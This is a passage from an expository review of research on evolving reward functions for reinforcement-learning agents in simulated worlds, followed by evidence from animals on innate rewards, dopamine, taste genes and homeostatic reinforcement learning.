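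Singh and colleagues also treat the boxes as an example of selection leaving the agent to learn locations. Their search could not have produced any other result, because none of the 54,000 reward functions could depend on location. Even if the search had included a reward for visiting the north-east corner, it probably would not have been selected, since only half of the layouts have a box there.

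The experiments support the claim that if an animal learns roughly as these agents do, and its ancestors lived in worlds where opening things led to food, selection would favour animals that found opening things rewarding. They provide no evidence that monkeys' interest in latches evolved this way.

### Breeding reward programs

In an earlier experiment, Singh and colleagues used the same six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another, and agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Fitness again counted only eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, an agent had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst.

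Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty for thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, the animals drank too much and ate too little. A mutation that introduced a slight dislike of thirst could therefore spread, but a strong dislike could leave animals worse off than having none.

A search over a fixed list can miss the best value if that value falls between two entries. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the list with genetic programming, which breeds small programs that each calculate a reward from the animal's state. The search gives each program to animals in a range of layouts, keeps the programs whose animals eat most, and varies them to produce the next generation. With the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, the best evolved program outperformed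 the best reward found by the exhaustive search.

The earlier searches could not produce programs that rewarded the animal for being in a particular place. Niekum then made this possible by adding the animal's coordinates to the programs' inputs. The search with coordinates lagged behind the one without them for about ten generations and ended with a reward that was only slightly better. Food and water move between corners from life to life, so coordinates can help only with what the layouts share, such as both always being in corners. The small gain fits the claim that animals learn locations during their lives rather than inheriting rewards for them. Niekum also added two or four random numbers as inputs, which slowed the search relatively little.

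The gains from searching for rewards depend on the problem. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggest that such a search might be particularly useful when environments vary, when they change over time, or when lifetimes are short. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the improvement in their unchanging world was statistically significant but seemed slight, and that it was larger when the world changed or the agents lived briefly. This agrees with the theory of bounded agents, since a better reward can add little when an agent lives long in a stable world. In a shorter account of the work, Niekum, Spector and Barto claim only that alternative rewards may help in some domains.

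### Changing the learner along with the reward

These searches evolved the reward for a learner whose design the experimenters had fixed. *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2008) also evolved settings of the learner, such as the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. The rewards it evolved were potential-based shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. One test was the standard mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine must first roll backwards up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other.

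Elfwing (2007) reports in *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* that the best combination of reward and settings improved performance at the start of learning more than tenfold and made learners settle on a robust policy more than 60 times faster. Because the two evolved together, these figures do not show how much of the gain came from the reward.

Early in the search, evolution produced learners that hardly explored and almost always took the action with the highest estimated value. The search also favoured learners that passed each reward back over only a few earlier steps. A good shaping reward gives the learner immediate feedback on whether a move was useful, so the learner has less need to explore or to trace a distant success back to its causes. But a learner that hardly explores depends heavily on its shaping reward being right. The evolved reward and the evolved learner suit each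 other, and may not work as well if either is replaced.

Elfwing and colleagues also evolved rewards and settings for a simulated robot that forages for battery packs, then used them in the real robot, which has two wheels and is 22 centimetres long. The real robot learned about as well as the simulated one. The simulator copied this robot and its surroundings, so the result shows that the evolved reward works despite the imperfections of real hardware, but not that it would suit another body or task.

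Sorg and colleagues developed a method for adjusting an agent's reward function during a single life. Earlier searches scored each agent only at the end and did not use what the experimenters knew about how it worked. The new method generalises policy gradient, a standard technique that estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the agent's choices, then shifts the parameters to make choices that lead to high scores more likely. In this method, the parameters belong to the reward function, which affects the agent's choices through its planning.

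For example, a rat that looks only one step ahead might get an internal reward of θ for a step to the right and −θ for a step to the left. It goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2θ)), which is half the time at θ = 0 and about 55 per cent of the time at θ = 0.1. If steps to the right tend to lead to more meals, the method raises θ. The rat still acts on its internal reward, while the engineer's count of meals determines how that reward changes.

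Sorg and colleagues used this method to improve the rewards of agents with various limitations. It is a less useful model of evolution because it has no population or inheritance and needs a running measure of fitness within a single life. Later meta-gradient methods also differentiate through the agent's own learning.

### Three goals in one game

The grid worlds are tiny, and in most of them fitness is the number of meals eaten. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) moved the search to the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Their learner controlled the right-hand paddle and used a neural network to estimate Q-values from the screen's pixels. They searched for rewards to serve three separate goals: winning points, losing points, and keeping each point going as long as possible, which they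 called cooperation.

Each signal set the reward at every step to 0 or 1 for each of three regions where the ball could be: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or behind the learner's own paddle. This gave eight possible signals. For example, 1-0-0 gives reward only while the ball is behind the opponent's paddle. Muszyński and colleagues began the search with three random signals. After every million steps of training, they tested the learners for 100,000 steps, removed the worst signal for each goal and introduced untried ones, until one signal remained for each goal. For comparison, they also trained learners on all eight signals without removing any. The table gives averages over eight tests in that comparison.

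| Reward signal | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-0-0, selected for winning | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| 0-0-0, selected for losing | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| 1-1-0, selected for cooperation | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| 0-1-0 | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| A single reward for each point won | 361 | 560 | 112 |
| Random play | 64 | 981 | 96 |

When the goal was winning, the search selected a reward signal close to the obvious one. It gives reward for as long as the ball is behind the opponent, while an ordinary score-based reward comes once per point. The score-based learner won slightly more points on average, but its progress was erratic, and it won no points in the test after three million steps. The signal selected for cooperation was less obvious, because it rewards scoring as well as keeping the ball in play. The learner gets no reward only when it misses, and missing less often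 makes rallies longer.

The signal selected for losing never gives any reward. Its learner made no significant progress at the game, so it lost nearly every point. A reward can therefore be selected without having taught the behaviour that selection favoured. Learners with several other signals lost just as reliably, and two of them lost more points on average than the learner with the selected signal.

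The signal selected for cooperation depended on when the search stopped, although Muszyński and colleagues describe all three selected signals as dominant. After eight million steps, points lasted 253 steps with 1-1-0 and 181 with 0-1-0. After another million, they lasted 223 and 229 steps, so one more round would have selected 0-1-0. The published results give only one figure for each signal at each test and do not show how much repeated training runs would differ.

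The difference between the goals is much clearer than the difference in this close contest. The eight signals, the learner and the game stayed the same, but the reward that suited winning was poor for losing and mediocre for cooperation. The search selected a reward based on a goal the experimenters had set in advance.

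## Simulated populations in which rewards evolve by birth and death

The reward searches in the box, worm and Pong experiments all used a fitness score, but some simulations have none. Their agents eat, age, reproduce and die, and a reward function spreads only if the agents that carry it leave descendants.

### Inherited evaluations

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and the evaluation network turns the same input into a number that rates the agent's present situation. Genes set the starting weights (connection strengths) in both networks. During the agent's life, learning changes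 the action network's weights but not the evaluation network's.

The internal reward is the change in this evaluation E from one step to the next:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

If an agent reaches a plant and its evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, learning makes the same move more likely in similar situations, while a fall in the evaluation makes it less likely. The formula looks like a shaping bonus with γ set to 1, but there is no other reward for it to supplement. The agent can still learn from these changes because it responds to each one as it happens instead of adding up a return.

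Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one. But Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world as closely as they could and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps.

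| Population | Average survival, in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | 133 |
| Random moves | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Populations that combined evolution and learning again did best, but they lasted only about 61 steps longer than populations that only learned, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. The design of the learner mattered more than adding evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of graded if-then rules, populations that learned but inherited nothing lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural populations that both learned and evolved. The 61-step gain also does not isolate the value of an evolved reward, because the agents inherited the starting weights of the action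 network along with the evaluation network.

Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit to test its long-term stability. Because agents inherit both networks, selection may gradually build good behaviour into the action network's starting weights (the Baldwin effect). Newborns would then need to learn less, and mutations that spoil the evaluation network would do less harm, so the inherited evaluations could decay while the population thrives.

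Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that good evaluations were easy to evolve in this world because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Those two quantities determine which agents reproduce and which die, so a network can evaluate states well just by giving a higher score for more of each. Batali and Grundy's own agents had to evaluate input whose link to fitness was much less obvious. In one of their worlds, the state is a string of four binary digits and each action flips one digit. Fitness rises in states with exactly two 1s and falls in states with three or four. With an explicit fitness score, some populations evolved evaluations that were fairly accurate but systematically distorted. The distortions often improved the agents' behaviour, as the theory of bounded agents would predict.

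### Food and effort

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed the complication of inherited behaviour. Their agents inherit a reward function, but every newborn starts with a randomly initialised network and has to learn how to act. The method comes from embodied evolution, a branch of robotics in which whether each robot reproduces depends on its own circumstances, not on a ranking by a central program. Elfwing and colleagues had used this method to evolve supplementary rewards, whereas Kanagawa and Doya evolved the whole reward function.

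The agents are discs that push themselves around a walled arena and eat food by touching it. Each item adds 1 to an agent's energy. An agent loses 0.001 energy per step when it keeps still and about 0.003 when it pushes hard, so one item lasts between about 330 and 1,000 steps.

At each step, an agent with energy e and age t dies with probability

h(t, e) = κ / (1 + α_e exp(β_e e)) + α_t exp(β_t t)

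The first term shrinks as energy rises, so hungry agents are more likely to die. The second is the risk from ageing, which doubles about every 173,000 steps. If ageing were the only danger, about 7 per cent of agents would reach a million steps. The chance of having a child rises with energy along an S-shaped curve, towards a maximum of 1 in 2,500 per step. A child has one parent, appears near the parent and takes 40 per cent of the parent's energy.

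The child also inherits the two weights in its parent's reward function:

r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used)

The factor of 0.01 is used because an agent uses force at every step but seldom eats. Mutation adds a random number to each weight. Half of these numbers are smaller than 0.02 in absolute value, but about 1 in 80 is larger than 1, so a weight occasionally changes a lot in a lineage. The reward does not directly include energy, age or offspring. An agent with a negative w_food would learn to avoid food, and selection would act on that behavior.

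Kanagawa and Doya started each run with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero and continued it for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs the food weights became almost entirely positive, and most ended above 4. With mutation but no selection, the weights spread out in every direction. If the sign of the food weight were random in each run, the probability of five positive runs would be 1 in 32. This calculation counts runs rather than agents because the thousands of agents alive towards the end of a run share ancestors.

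The weight for effort came out slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in two. A slight dislike of effort saves energy. The strong liking surprised Kanagawa and Doya because it wastes energy, and they guess that it helps the very young. A newborn that has never eaten gets nothing from a reward for food, but a reward for pushing gets it moving straight away, which brings it into contact with food. An adult that already knows how to forage would still be rewarded for useless movement, so they suggest that rewards may need to change with age.

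The three-to-two split could also be due to chance. But drift should produce a strong dislike of effort as often as a strong liking, and none of the five runs ended with a strong dislike. Selection probably prevented that outcome, even if it did not favor either of the other two outcomes.

Selection acted more strongly on rewards when food was harder to find. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents ate more than four times as much per step, and their food weights stayed only slightly above zero. When food always appeared around the centre, reward weights barely evolved, because an agent that can live on the food it bumps into gains little from a reward for eating. When the patch of food moved to a new corner after every 1,000 items eaten, food weights became clearly positive again and weights for effort were mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya argue that learning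 matters more when food moves, and that this favours rewards that save energy.

Kanagawa and Doya also added a second food with its own reward weight. In one version, this food was poor, giving only 0.2 energy, and its weight ranged from negative to positive. Disliking poor food may help an agent focus on better food. In another version, the second food was poisonous and took energy away, yet its weight was positive in most runs. The weight for ordinary food became strongly positive in both versions. They conclude that the most important reward is stable while the lesser ones vary, much as people's tastes do.

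Eating poison can seriously harm an agent, though. Perhaps agents that liked ordinary food far more ate too little poison for selection to correct the reward for poison. That would fit Hamidi and Deacon's suggestion that an animal may have a particular reward merely because it was not fatal.

### Predators and pitfalls

Prey cannot learn from being eaten, and Samuelson and Swinkels explained the fear of snakes by a similar limit on learning. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested whether such a fear would evolve by adding predators, which also learned from inherited rewards. A predator that catches a prey gains 60 per cent of its energy. Both species have the same kind of reward function:

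r = w_eat × (meals) + 0.01 × w_act × (effort) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of the nearest prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of the nearest predator)

Closeness is 0 when the agent senses nothing and 1 at contact. In this model, a prey with a negative w_pred fears predators, and a prey with a positive w_prey likes being near other prey.

Fear became the dominant trait in three of the five runs with the standard settings. In the other two, most prey found the sight of a predator rewarding, and these populations also evolved a strong liking for company. The experimenters hypothesize that living in groups made individual escape less necessary.

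They looked for evidence by tracing family trees. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. Prey in one lineage were mostly attracted to predators and gathered in larger groups. Prey in the other were more afraid, spent more time alone and turned more sharply when a predator was close. The two lineages lived side by side for millions of steps before the fearful one outnumbered the other. This agrees with the hypothesis, but it does not show that the groups protected the prey in them. Fixing w_prey at zero and checking whether fear evolved every time would be a more direct test.

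The coexistence of the two lineages also shows that a reward's success in this design depends on the other animals, unlike in a search with a fixed score. In the box world, each reward had the same expected number of meals whatever other animals did. Here, the number of descendants that fearful prey leave depends on how many predators there are, how they hunt and how the other prey behave. All of these change as the populations evolve, so a reward that spreads in one period may decline in the next.

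The strongest evidence that predators caused the fear comes from simulations in which Kanagawa and Doya compared three sizes of predator mouth. Predators catch prey that touch their mouths, so a larger mouth makes them better hunters. When predators had larger mouths, prey evolved more fear, a greater liking for company, and a smaller reward for food.

Predators with large mouths often evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint keeps predators from wiping out their food supply. But a greedy predator should leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours while the prey last. Restraint could still prevail if greedy populations died out, and the predators in one large-mouth run did die out after a sudden fall in prey. Kanagawa and Doya left that run out of their comparison and analysed it separately.

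A harsher environment did not always lead to more fear. When food grew back more slowly, fear hardly changed, because the average number of predators fell from 23 to 18, and more prey evolved a preference for being alone. When food grew back faster, most prey became attracted to predators, but this result comes from only 5 of 13 runs because extinctions were frequent.

A final experiment replaced the predators with pitfalls, which stay in one place and take 10 units of energy from any agent that hits them. In all five of the runs that avoided extinction, agents evolved to find pitfalls rewarding. Food tended to collect around the pitfalls, so agents that went near them ate well, and a well-fed agent could survive three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear evolved because predators hunt, kill and multiply, but the pitfalls differed from predators in all three respects and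 also had extra food around them. The swamp in Samuelson and Swinkels' example also stays still, but it kills without warning. A fairer test of whether fear evolves only when the threat moves would use deadly pitfalls with no extra food around them.

### What the experimenter still decides

Removing the fitness score leaves the experimenter with one less decision, but the rules for birth and death still determine which agents leave descendants. In their first study, Kanagawa and Doya set the agents' energy use so that populations would survive. When they doubled the basic energy use, nine of ten populations died out within about a million steps, and when they doubled the energy used for movement, all ten died out. Their results therefore come from worlds they had made hard enough for rewards to matter but easy enough for agents with nearly random rewards to survive.

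The experimenters also chose what a reward could depend on. An agent could sense its own energy, but its reward function could not use it, so food was as rewarding to a full agent as to a starving one. Neither satiety nor curiosity could evolve. In the predator study, prey sensed only what was in front of them, so they could stop the unpleasant signal by turning their backs, even if the predator was still approaching. The experimenters measured this turning as avoidance.

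The first study limited every weight to between −10 and 10 and allowed occasional large mutations, so weights could also become large by drift alone. By itself, a food weight of 5 is therefore weak evidence of selection. Agreement between runs is better evidence, as are the changes in rewards when the experimenters altered the food supply or the predators.

### Rewards that count survival or genes

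Other researchers skip the evolution of rewards and write survival or reproduction into the reward function themselves. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from the fact that an agent's chance of surviving many steps is the product of its chances at each step. Reinforcement learners add rewards up, and logarithms turn products into sums, so Yoshida sets the reward to

r = log P(alive at the next step, given the present state)

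If the chances of surviving two successive steps are 0.9 and 0.8, their natural logarithms are −0.105 and −0.223. These add up to the logarithm of 0.72, the chance of surviving both steps. The reward is zero when survival is certain and negative otherwise.

When the future is uncertain, the learner maximises the average logarithm of its chance of survival, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average chance. For example, a plan with a 50 per cent chance of survival scores −0.69, while a plan that leads with equal probability to a 90 or 10 per cent chance scores −1.20, although the overall chance is the same. The learner therefore prefers steady risks to variable ones, even when this does not improve its chance of survival.

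Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid that contained food and poison. The agent's battery lost 1 unit at each step and gained 5 from food. Survival was certain with the battery at 60 and less likely the further it was from 60. Eating poison halved the chance of survival. The reward had no term for food, but the agent learned to eat, avoid poison and keep its battery near 60. The agent's body had to supply the survival probability, and Yoshida suggests that evolution might provide it. He also warns that this reward may not be the best for fast learning.

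Staying alive is only part of fitness, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes the two share. Suppose that helping costs the helper c and benefits the other agent by b. If they share a fraction h of their genes, helping raises the helper's reward when

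c < h × b

This matches Hamilton's rule, which says when natural selection favours helping a relative. If c is 1 and b is 2, an agent should help anyone who shares more than half of its genes. Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 learners, each with a different set of six genes. Each learner could tell its opponents apart but could not see their genes. The learners came to cooperate above the level of similarity that the rule predicts, and without the shared reward they all refused to help. In a second experiment, learners could not recognise their opponents, and cooperation was more common when they mostly met genetically identical neighbours.

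The agreement with Hamilton's rule is unsurprising because the reward contains the rule's inequality and the learners considered only immediate payoffs. The experiments show that simple learners can find the behaviour this reward favours, but not how such a reward could evolve. Rosseau and colleagues leave evolving populations to future work.

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) rewarded agents for copies of their genes in a simulated world with births and deaths. At every step, a living agent's reward is the sum of the fractions of its genes carried by each living agent, including itself. If it has 32 genes and its only living relative shares 16 of them, it receives 1.5. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies that will exist later, with copies further in the future counting for less. Computing this final reward exactly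 would require simulating the future, so the method estimates it from the values that surviving relatives have learned.

In one grid world, where children were exact copies of their parents, agents first learned to gather food and attack everyone they met. When they began to reproduce, they often attacked their own relatives, but later they learned to recognise and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. An agent could learn this because the reward at death counted its relatives' future success towards its own return.

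Abrantes and colleagues also compared their learners with a standard evolutionary algorithm that searched directly for good network weights. The learners formed larger populations and lived longer, and when families of both kinds shared a world, the learners' families quickly drove the others to extinction. But the other families did not learn from inherited rewards, so the contest does not show that rewarding gene copies works better than rewarding food.

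A reward for gene copies also requires a count of genes across the whole world, which no animal has. Abrantes and colleagues say their reward is possible only in a simulation. They say it always aligns with fitness but may not be the best reward for a learner. For the runs in which agents learned to spare and feed their relatives, the researchers used a denser version of the reward, a change they made elsewhere to speed up training.

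## Evidence from animals and people

Researchers can directly inspect the reward function of an agent in a simulated population, because it is a short list of numbers. Biologists have to infer a rat's reward function from what the animal works for, what it learns and how its neurons respond, and then investigate separately whether selection produced it.

### Rewards present at birth

The most direct evidence for an innate reward comes from animals too young to have learned it. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of different solutions on the tongues of newborn babies before their first feed. Sugar made them relax and suck, and bitter quinine made them grimace. These responses could be reflexes, which don't require a reward.

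But sugar also makes newborns learn. In 1984 Elliott Blass, Judith Ganchrow and Steiner stroked the foreheads of babies two to 48 hours old just before giving them sugar water. The babies began to turn their heads and suck when stroked, and most cried when the sugar stopped coming. The experiment doesn't rule out all earlier experience, because babies swallow fluid in the womb, but it leaves very little time for sweetness to have become a secondary reinforcer.

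This kind of learning has a counterpart in the brain. Each Q-learning update moves the old estimate by the learning rate times an error:

δ = r + γ × the highest Q in the next state − old Q(s, a)

When the rat in the barn first finds grain, r is 1 and the rat's old estimate is 0. The run ends there, so no next state adds anything and δ is 1. Once the rat fully expects the grain, δ is 0 and learning stops. If the grain is then missing, δ is −1.

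Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reviews recordings from single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in awake monkeys. Like δ, the neurons' response to a reward follows the difference between that reward and the monkey's prediction, rising when the reward is better than predicted and falling when it is worse. Dopamine is probably not the only teaching signal. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, animals will also work for electrical stimulation of the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum, where some neurons carry prediction errors too.

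These recordings are good evidence that brains learn from reward roughly as Q-learners do, but much weaker evidence about which rewards are innate, because δ mixes the reward with learned predictions. For example, a light that a monkey has learned to associate with juice also activates dopamine neurons, even though monkeys have no innate liking for that light. To separate primary reward from learned value, researchers need to study newborns or animals raised without the relevant experience.

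The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls builds a theory of motivation on this separation in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*. He proposes that genes specify a set of goals, which learning can later re-evaluate, and that the animal works out how to reach them. He adds that the different rewards must be similar in size so that the animal pursues each of them at least sometimes, since an animal that always valued food over water would die of thirst. This condition did not apply to the single-reward simulations.

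### Cats, hummingbirds and sugar

If selection shapes rewards, species with different diets should find different things rewarding. Sugar is a good test because most mammals like it and biologists know the receptor that detects it. But cats can't tell sugar water from plain water when offered both, and *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that their taste nerves respond to salt, sour and bitter but not to sugars.

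In *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, Li, Li and colleagues (2005) traced this indifference to a defective gene. A mammal's sweet receptor is made of two joined proteins. In cats, the gene for one looks normal, but the gene for the other lacks a stretch of 247 DNA letters. The deletion shifts how the rest of the gene is read and produces an early stop signal. The researchers found no trace of the gene's activity using more than 70 molecular probes. Six other cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion.

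*Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* notes that several strict meat-eaters lost the gene independently, which is harder to attribute to chance than a loss in one lineage. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* describes a survey of 42 bat species in which selection had preserved the gene in all but three vampire bat species, which live on blood. The match with diet isn't perfect. *A Matter of Taste* points out that ferrets and Canadian otters eat meat and still have an intact gene.

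It is harder to tell whether the loss of sweet taste or the meat diet came first, because the pattern across species fits either order. Li and colleagues think the loss was very likely an important event in the evolution of the cat's carnivorous behaviour. Yet they also found several further stop signals in the same gene, which they take as a sign that selection no longer protects it. If the cat's ancestors already lived on meat, a mutation that broke the gene would have done them little harm, and the taste for sugar would have decayed because nothing maintained it.

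Unlike cats, which lost the ability to taste sugar, hummingbirds gained it. *The avian taste system* explains that birds descend from meat-eating dinosaurs and lack the gene that is broken in cats. Yet hummingbirds live largely on nectar and strongly prefer sugar. Mutations altered a different receptor, which normally detects amino acids, so that it responds to sugars. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* dated the change by reconstructing ancestral receptors and testing them. The receptor of the common ancestor of hummingbirds and swifts did not respond strongly to sugars, but the receptor of the ancestor of all living hummingbirds did, so the change happened at least 22 million years ago.

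This evidence does not show that the brain's reward for sweetness changed in cats. Sugar produces a reward in at least two steps. A receptor turns the sugar molecule into a nerve signal, and the signal then produces the reward. Cats may have lost only the first step. If the rest of the pathway survives, a cat with a working receptor would like sugar immediately.

An experiment on mice shows that the steps can be changed separately. In 2003, Charles Zuker's group and their collaborators gave the sweet-sensing cells of mice a receptor for a synthetic drug that mice normally can't taste. The altered mice were attracted to the drug because it excited these cells, and they did not need any new liking in the brain.

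Hummingbirds may have acquired their taste for nectar in the same way, since the receptor that changed already detected something worth eating. The bird as a whole has a new reward function, because sugar is now rewarding and previously was not, but its brain may have kept the old function and received a new input. The comparisons therefore show inherited changes in what animals will work for, broadly in line with their diets. They don't show selection adjusting the weight on a reward, as it did with the food weights in Kanagawa and Doya's populations.

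### Reward as the reduction of need

Receptors can't account for why the same grain is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. Hull proposed that reward is the reduction of a drive. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turns this idea into a formula that a reinforcement learner can use.

Suppose the body regulates several quantities, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. Each has a current level h and an ideal level h*, the setpoint. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its setpoints:

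D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal with a single need has a drive equal to the square of its deficit. A meal worth 2 units that reduces a food deficit from 10 to 8 lowers the drive from 100 to 64, a reward of 36. The same meal gives a reward of 12 if the deficit starts at 4. If an animal with a food deficit of 4 is also 10 units short of water, the reward is about 1.2, because thirst makes up nearly all of the drive. These results match experiments in which hungrier rats work harder for food and a strong need suppresses interest in unrelated rewards.

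The main theorem concerns what a learner with this reward will do over time. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if it discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the discounted sum of its drives lowest. For a path that ends at the setpoint,

discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ) × discounted drives

where D₀ is the drive at the start. As D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, raising the left side means lowering the drives.

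An animal with a drive of 10 and γ = 0.9 earns a reward of 10 if it goes straight to the setpoint. If its drive first rises to 20 and then falls to zero, it earns −10 and then 20, which is discounted to 18, for a total of 8. Without discounting, both routes would earn 10, because the gains and losses cancel just as shaping bonuses do, and the animal would have no reason to avoid the dangerous detour.

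Keramati and Gutkin conclude that a stable body requires discounting, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because the need for discounting comes from their decision to reward changes in the drive. An animal punished at every step by the size of its current drive would total −20 on the detour and 0 on the direct route, so it would prefer the direct route without any discounting.

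Unlike Hull's theory, this one can explain why animals act before they have a need. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, rats received alcohol every day after a distinctive signal, and over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns to warm itself at the signal because doing so reduces how far its temperature will later deviate from normal.

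The effects of food and water that bypass the mouth are also hard to explain with Hull's theory. In experiments that David McFarland published in 1969, thirsty birds learned to peck a new key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Yet they stopped after the same total either way, so both satisfied them equally. Keramati and Gutkin infer that reward depends on an estimate, based on taste and feel, of what the food or drink will do, while satiety depends on what it actually does. The estimate makes reward prompt, since digestion is slow. But it can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes as if it will reduce hunger but doesn't.

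For very tasty foods, the theory adds a fixed bonus T to the reward. With the squared drive above, the agent then behaves as if its setpoint were higher by T/(2K), where K is the nourishment in each portion. For example, a bonus of 4 on portions of 2 makes it overeat by 1 unit. The bonus describes overeating more than it explains it, because Keramati and Gutkin added T to produce the effect.

The reward also protects agents with no knowledge of danger. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their setpoint, and over 1,500 steps none moved further than 61 units from it. Each step away brought an immediate punishment, so the agents turned back long before they reached extreme states. Body temperature gives this kind of graded warning but a snake doesn't, so Samuelson and Swinkels needed a separate explanation for fear.

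*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later extended the theory to the dopamine responses of animals that lack salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extended it to eating over long periods. But the theory covers only rewards tied to a quantity the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that it doesn't explain why novelty or company is rewarding, so White's objection that a bored monkey has no tissue deficit still applies. They suggest that evolution sets the setpoints and the exponents n and m, but they don't model how.

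### Getting used to things, and wanting more

People get used to good fortune, and they judge what they have against what they hoped for. Both habits seem designed to make them miserable. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether a reward function with these features might nevertheless produce better learners. They used the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues, with food in a grid world as the measure of success, and gave Q-learners the internal reward

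f = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is 1 for each step on the food, −1 on poison and 0 elsewhere. The second term subtracts what the agent already expected from that action, so an expected reward counts for less. The third term subtracts an aspiration level ρ, a fixed standard that the experimenters chose and that did not depend on how other agents did.

For each world, Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level. The table gives the average total of r over a lifetime. Lifetimes differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

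| World | Food only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent may stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moved away after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moved away after eating | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

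Aspiration helps in the same way the hunger penalty helped the animals in the box world, by making places the agent has tried look worse than places it hasn't. Dubey and colleagues report that this advantage isn't just the effect of higher starting estimates. But by the arithmetic from the box world, a fixed aspiration of 0.9 leads this kind of learner to exactly the same choices as starting all its estimates at 90.

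When the food moves, an agent that values it less gives up on the old place sooner. In a world of four cells, the estimate for the food cell climbs towards 100 if only food is rewarded and towards 5 if the agent has an aspiration of 0.95. After the food disappears, the first empty step lowers either estimate by about 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.1, so the agent rewarded only for food has far more to unlearn. Habituation makes an agent give up on the old place even sooner, because the absence of an expected meal is a punishment.

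Adding expectation also prevents agents from learning to avoid food, which aspiration alone can cause. In a simplified version of the large grid, eating sent the agent back to the start, where it had been disappointed so often that its estimate of that location's value was very low. Some agents with only an aspiration began to avoid the food, and one took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Agents that also used expectation came to expect little at the start, so they were no longer disappointed there and did not develop the aversion.

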